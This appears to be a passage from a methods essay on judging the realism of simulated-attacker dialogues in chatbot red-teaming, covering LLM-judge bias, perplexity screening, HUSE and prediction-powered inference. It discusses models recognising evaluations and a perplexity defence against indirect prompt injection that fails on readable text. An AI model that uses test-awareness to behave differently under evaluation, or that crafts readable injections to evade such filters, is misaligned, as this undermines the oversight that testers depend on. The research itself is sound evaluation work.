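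Neither figure measures whether messages come in a believable order. For the booking conversations, the researchers labelled each turn by what it does, such as making a request, giving information or saying thank you, and measured the distance between human and simulated patterns on a scale where 0 means identical. The chat version of Qwen2.5-14B was closer to people than the base version when single messages were counted (0.119 against 0.175), but the two were almost equal for sequences of three turns (0.321 against 0.325). The chat version therefore had a more human mix of requests and answers, but was hardly better at putting them in a human order.

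A combination of two models did best on these sequences (0.280). A base model wrote several possible messages, and a chat model picked one but could not edit it. The experiment simulated only one message in each sequence, so it doesn't show whether any of these models could keep up a human pattern over a long conversation.

### How well people predict a user's next message

Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Robotic?*, tested people on the simulator's task. Twelve of the researchers saw only the user's first message and the chatbot's reply from WildChat conversations. They then wrote what they thought the user would say next, or predicted that the user would leave. They did this for 1,273 turns. Nine language models, now fairly old, did the same task.

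The researchers compared the predictions with the real messages on 21 measures, including length, politeness, grammar and meaning. People's predictions resembled the real messages only weakly. They were no closer than the models' predictions on vocabulary, meaning or style, though they were closer on sentence structure. Since most people couldn't reproduce what the user wrote, a simulator shouldn't fail a realism test just because it didn't either. It is more useful to ask whether its message is among the many that a user might have sent.

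The models differed most clearly from real users in when they ended the conversation. In the 2,000 English conversations used to compare the models, 1,239 users left after the chatbot's first reply, but the models kept talking between 87% and 99% of the time. The study scored predictions of leaving with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both catching real departures and avoiding false ones. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.21, people scored 0.60, and a coin toss would score 0.55. If the users in the sample that people judged left at the same rate, predicting a departure every time would have scored about 0.77, which is higher than people scored.

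Red-teaming conversations often run for many turns, and this alone makes them unusual. Most people who are told that a leap year has 366 days, for example, will probably accept it or end the conversation. Some do keep arguing, so it is still worth testing models with long arguments.

### Checking the judge

A language-model judge is a third measure of naturalness, alongside perplexity and human ratings. It is popular because it is cheap and can process thousands of long transcripts. However, it has biases that are easy to overlook, so testers need to check it against human ratings before they rely on it.

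In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon showed two judges the same pairs of transcripts in both orders. The test transcripts' win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher when they came second with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and 7 to 9 points higher with Claude Opus 4.5. Averaging the two orders removes this bias from the final figure, but the pairwise results still disagreed with separate scoring. When the judges scored each transcript separately, every real one scored higher than every test, which implies a win rate of zero for the tests. In pairs, with the order balanced, Sonnet gave the tests a win rate of 28% to 45%, and Opus gave them 4% to 7%.

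The study used only ten real transcripts and two kinds of scenario, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues obtained with Sonnet 4.5. Their improvement from 4.6% is more trustworthy than the 32.8% itself, because the same judge assessed both versions.

The chatbot's replies can also affect a judge's score. In EvalDetectBench, the identity of the model in the real conversations accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores. Judges from all three companies rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. If two attackers talk to different chatbots, a judge may score one attacker higher because of its chatbot's replies.

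A tester can check a judge by having people assess a sample of the same pairs, and by including some pairs in which both conversations are real. If the judge regularly mistakes the hostile conversation in these real pairs for the test, the win rates it gives adversarial dialogues will be too low. The customer study suggests that people aren't always right when they disagree with the judge.

The choice of judge should also depend on what the tester is worried about. If the target might recognise the test, its own ability to do so matters more than people's, so Ahlqvist and colleagues use a copy of the target as the judge. They treat the suspicions a model voices unprompted as a lower limit on its awareness, and its success at picking out tests when asked as closer to an upper limit. If the tester wants to claim that a real user might behave like the one in the dialogue, people who have read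 many real conversations are much better judges than a copy of the target.

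## Ways to combine perplexity with human inspection

A tester can calculate the perplexity of thousands of dialogues but can usually pay people to read only a few hundred. There is a reasonable case for relying on perplexity alone, because it costs very little to calculate and anyone who uses the same model and settings gets the same figure, whereas raters get tired and change their standards.

Perplexity also catches gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity limit as a defence against emails that carry hidden instructions for Google's Gemini models. The limit worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that writes readable text. The check may need no extra computing, because a model already calculates the word probabilities that perplexity is based on when it processes the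 email.

But attacker models now mostly write readable text, and the perplexity limit did badly on readable text. Even with gibberish, the result can depend on how the tester prepares the text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on junk web pages designed to trap the programs that collect training data. In one collection, 68.1% of the pages passed with their formatting tags, which are very easy to predict, and 1.2% passed without them. Text from another junk source was more predictable than ordinary web pages.

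A repeatable score can still be consistently wrong. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared translation systems using scores from a language model. The scores gave very narrow 95% confidence intervals, but these contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. Scoring more translations would have narrowed the intervals without making them more accurate.

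### Screening out unusual perplexities

The simplest way to combine the two is to screen dialogues by perplexity before people read them. The tester measures the perplexity of a set of matched human dialogues, discards any attacker dialogue whose perplexity falls outside the range of most human ones, and has people read a sample of the rest. This assumes that unnatural dialogues tend to have unusual perplexities.

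The perplexity range needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. The unusually predictable Mistral rewrites in Paneru's study would pass any screen that rejected only high-perplexity text. *SynthCoder* (2025) uses both limits to clean code for training, discarding the 5% of samples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. Because these limits are percentiles of the collection being cleaned, the screen always removes a tenth of it, whatever its quality. A red-teaming study should instead base its limits on the perplexity of human dialogues.

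Perplexity limits don't transfer well between kinds of text. For *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), researchers read examples to choose limits for detecting garbled text in scanned documents. They settled on 2,310 for a collection of American newspapers and 1,500 for one of European Union documents.

A strict perplexity cutoff removes some good text. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, screened machine-written text in Indian languages with a default cutoff at the 80th percentile of a validation set, which a fifth of the validation texts would fail. Yet all their filters together removed only 1.5% to 4.8% of the generated text, depending on its source. Either the generated text was more predictable than the validation text, or the final cutoffs were looser than the default.

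Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 dialogues about leap years, of which 200 are unnatural. The tester keeps only those whose perplexity falls within the middle 95% of scores for human dialogues. If the 800 natural ones have the same distribution of scores as human dialogues, the screen will wrongly reject 5% of them, or 40. If it also catches half of the unnatural ones, it will reject another 100.

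| | Natural | Unnatural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Rejected | 40 | 100 | 140 |

The share of unnatural dialogues has fallen from 20% to 11.6%, but 100 of them remain. Narrowing the perplexity range may not remove many more, because their perplexities are ordinary, perhaps because the fault is a user who changes his story halfway through. A range that kept only the middle 80% of perplexities would also reject 160 natural dialogues.

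People therefore have to read some of the dialogues that passed. If they read 100 and find 12 unnatural, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unnatural dialogues in the whole group is about 7% to 20%. They should also read some that failed, because the 40 natural ones are likely to include the slang, dialect and typing errors that raise perplexity. If attacks written that way succeed more often against the target model, removing those dialogues will also make the model look safer than it is.

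Suppose people read 50 of the rejected dialogues as well and find 36 unnatural. The tester can then estimate the rate before screening, but she has to weight each group by its size:

0.86 × 12% + 0.14 × 72% = 20.4%

Simply pooling the 150 dialogues would give 48 out of 150, or 32%, because people read a much larger share of the rejected group.

If the screen accepts or rejects whole dialogues, the tester must also set its range from whole human dialogues. If she instead sets a 95% range from single messages and rejects any five-message dialogue with at least one message outside it, she will reject about 23% of natural dialogues (1 − 0.95⁵, if the scores are independent). She can avoid this by basing the limits on the highest and lowest message scores in each human dialogue. She also needs many human dialogues, because with 200, only five lie beyond each limit, and a few odd ones could move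 that limit a long way.

### HUSE

Screening applies perplexity first and human inspection afterwards. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) proposed using both at once in a measure called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). They were responding to research on text generators that often had people rate the output of one decoding method but calculated perplexity for another. This made a model look both good and varied when it could only be one at a time.

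HUSE measures how hard it is to tell human text from machine text. It is based on an ideal classifier, one that makes as few errors as possible on an equal mix of the two. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this classifier needs only the probability that a person would write the text in that context and the probability that the generator would. It labels the text human whenever the first probability is larger.

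A tester can calculate the probability that the generator produces a given text, but not the probability that a human would write it. The researchers estimated the human probability by asking 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each text was, from 0 (invalid) to 5 (very typical), and averaging the ratings. For Reddit comments, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each comment occurred.

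In practice, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Collect 100 human texts and 100 from the generator, written in reply to the same contexts.
2. For each text, record the average typicality rating and the generator's log probability divided by length. The second number is log perplexity with the sign reversed, with the generator as its own scoring model.
3. For each text, find the 16 other texts with the most similar pair of numbers, and guess that it came from whichever source is more common among them.
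4. Multiply the share of wrong guesses by two.

The result is 0 if the classifier is always right and 1 if it does no better than a coin toss. Repeating the calculation with only the typicality ratings gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. Any extra mistakes that the classifier makes without the probabilities must be due to missing variety, so the diversity score is

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

A simple case shows why the two numbers work better together. Suppose real users have four equally common ways of disputing the leap-year answer, and the attacker always uses the same one. All four are equally typical, so a classifier with only the ratings is wrong half the time, and HUSE-Q is 1. But the attacker's probability for the other three objections is zero, so any message that uses one of them must come from a person. A classifier that also has these probabilities guesses "machine" only for the objection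 the attacker uses, and is wrong only when a person sent it, which is one message in eight. HUSE and HUSE-D are therefore both 0.25.

An attacker that writes varied messages, some of them nonsense, has the opposite fault. It may assign similar probabilities to its own nonsense and to human messages, but people will rate the nonsense as atypical.

The researchers tested HUSE on four tasks. For chit-chat, they trained a model on 37.3 million pairs of Reddit comments and replies. They sampled its replies at the normal temperature of 1.0 and again at 0.7, which favours probable words more strongly.

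| Task and method | HUSE | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chit-chat, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chit-chat, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| News headlines, temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| News headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings, copied from real stories | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
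| Single news sentences, temperature 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Lowering the temperature made the chit-chat replies almost indistinguishable from human ones when the classifier used only the ratings, as it was wrong 46% of the time. When the classifier also used the probabilities, it was wrong only 24.5% of the time. A study that relied only on human ratings would have reported a great success and missed the loss of variety.

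Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that a lower temperature makes machine text easier to identify overall. Their main results support this well, but for chit-chat, the fall in HUSE from 0.56 to 0.49 amounts to about seven more correct guesses out of 200, which could easily be chance.

After the Buffalo Bills dismissed their president, the human headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", got the same typicality rating as the model's plainer version, 4.3. The classifier still identified it as human because the model would almost never have written "front office" at the lower temperature.

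A low HUSE score is good evidence that two kinds of text differ, but a high score doesn't prove that they are alike, because a classifier with better information might still separate them. The crowdworkers' ratings are one weak point. The researchers thought that up to 20% of individual answers were of poor quality, though averaging made up for much of this. Fifty texts were often enough for a stable result, but the harder tasks needed 20 or more raters per text. At the study's rate of one dollar for 25 ratings, a full set of 4,000 ratings would cost $160 before fees.

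Cedro and Martens object that HUSE can't be computed automatically, which limits its use. That matters less to a tester who plans to pay raters anyway. Her bigger problem is obtaining the attacker's probabilities. She needs them for the human messages as well as for the attacker's own, and under the exact settings that produced the attacker's text. This is possible with an open-weight model that writes each message directly. It is much harder in three common situations:

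- A company that rents out a model over the internet may not reveal the probability of a text that somebody else wrote.
- A model that reasons before it writes could reach the same message by many routes, and its true probability is the sum over all of them.
- An attacker that drafts several messages and picks one has no simple probability at all.

Many decoding methods also rule out improbable words. A human message containing such a word then has a probability of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. The tester would have to replace the logarithm with some very low number, which is reasonable because the attacker couldn't have written that message.

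Hashimoto and colleagues tested HUSE only on single sentences, so applying it to whole conversations would go beyond their evidence. People have a good sense of how common a short Reddit comment is, but probably little idea how common a particular six-turn argument with a chatbot is, so their ratings would be a poorer substitute for the human probability. It would be safer to apply HUSE to one user message at a time, with the real conversation so far as context, although this would still miss a user whose story changes later on.

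### Correcting an automatic score with human labels

If the tester only wants to know what share of an attacker's dialogues people would call natural, prediction-powered inference can estimate it by combining an easily computed score for every dialogue with human labels for a few. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and many researchers now use it to evaluate language models, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes.

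Suppose a program classifies 86% of all the dialogues as natural, and people then label a random sample of 200. The program had classified 90% of that sample as natural, but people label only 75% of it natural. The program therefore overestimated the share of natural dialogues in the sample by 15 points, and the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 86 − 15 = 71%.

The estimate is lower than the 75% that people gave because the sample seems to have been slightly better than the collection, with 90% passing the program's test instead of 86%. Written another way, the calculation adjusts the human figure for this difference:

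estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (score average on everything − score average on the sample)

The result is 75 + (86 − 90) = 71 when λ is 1, and 75 when λ is 0, because the score then has no effect.

The correction works on average however bad the score is, provided that the sample is random. It makes the estimate more precise only if the score and the human labels agree dialogue by dialogue. Two programs can both class 90% of the sample as natural while people class 75% of it as natural, and still be very different in value. The first program might pass every dialogue that people call natural and also 15% that they don't. The second might pass 90% at random. If the whole collection is very large, the 95% margins of error are:

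| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.0 points |
| Corrected, first program (λ = 1) | ±4.9 points |
| Corrected, second program (λ = 1) | ±7.3 points |

The second program makes the estimate worse than using no program, because its random errors add noise. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing λ from the data. The best value is 0.83 for the first program, which gives an estimate of 71.7%, and 0 for the second, which leaves the human figure of 75%.

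Gao and colleagues show that, with the best λ and plenty of unlabelled texts, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the score and those labels. The first program's scores have a correlation of 0.58 with human labels, which reduces the number needed by a third, so 200 labels are as useful as 300 would be without the scores. A correlation of 0.3 would save only 9%.

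In practice, the savings can be small. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used an early version of the method on summaries and answers to questions, and saved 7% to 13% of the human labels. One of their automatic measures ranked question-answering systems much as people did, but its correlation with people's judgements of one system's individual answers was only 0.31. It usually gave bad answers low scores, but often gave good answers low scores too.

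Disagreement among raters also limits how much an automatic score can reduce the number of human labels needed. When people scored the overall quality of summaries, their disagreement about each summary was as large as the real differences between summaries, so even a perfect automatic score could at most halve the number of labels. Chaganty and colleagues got much steadier results by asking people to correct a summary and measuring how much they changed. A tester could similarly ask raters to rewrite a message as a real user would send it, although the amount of rewriting isn't quite the same as naturalness.

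Perplexity can serve as the automatic score without conversion, because the score and the ratings don't have to use the same scale and a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one. But the likelihood trap can leave the overall correlation close to zero, so the distance between a dialogue's log perplexity and the average for human dialogues would probably work better. The tester should choose this formula before she sees the labels, or use separate labels to choose it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to build the score and to correct it makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

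Very small samples cause a similar problem. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the standard significance test gave too many false positives when there were few labels, and they recommend a permutation test instead. They also found that comparing two translation systems on the same inputs was nearly always more precise than using different inputs, so two attackers should likewise get the same scenarios.

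The corrected figure is still only an average of people's labels, so any fault in the question they answered affects it, and it doesn't measure how varied the dialogues are. It also doesn't identify which unlabelled dialogues are unnatural.

### Choosing which dialogues people read

The automatic score can also help before labelling begins, by making the sample more representative. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on collections of language-model answers that people had already judged. They hid the judgements, used each method to select a limited number to reveal, and compared the resulting estimate with the true average.

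The researchers got good results with a simple method. They sorted the answers by automatic score into ten groups, took a random sample from each in proportion to its size, and averaged the human judgements with each group weighted by its size. On the tasks about which answer people preferred, sampling without the groups gave an average squared error 7% to 62% higher for the same number of labels. With the groups, also correcting the estimate with the score reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best possible weights, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the score.

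A tester can sort adversarial dialogues by perplexity, divide the list into groups, and have people read some from each, which ensures that they see both the most and the least predictable dialogues. With only about 100 labels, fewer groups may be better. In one of the collections, five groups per type of task gave a smaller error than ten, which left most groups with two labels each.

A tester who skips dialogues with ordinary perplexities could miss faults that perplexity doesn't detect. Liu and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, moving human labels away from groups with confident automatic scores, and the effect on the error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the rule cut the top group's labels from 25 to 5 because almost all its scores were close to 1, but people had approved only 77% of that group.

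Using the labels so far to choose the next dialogues also needs care. When Liu and colleagues used early labels to decide how to allocate later ones and then pooled them all, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to fix the sample sizes in advance.

To find faults rather than estimate how common they are, a reviewer can read the most suspicious material: text with the highest and lowest perplexity, messages that are far more predictable in context than alone, and the longest conversations. Ratings of this hand-picked material should not count toward the average. Reading twenty or thirty dialogues from the same attacker side by side also helps the reviewer catch phrases that recur across conversations.
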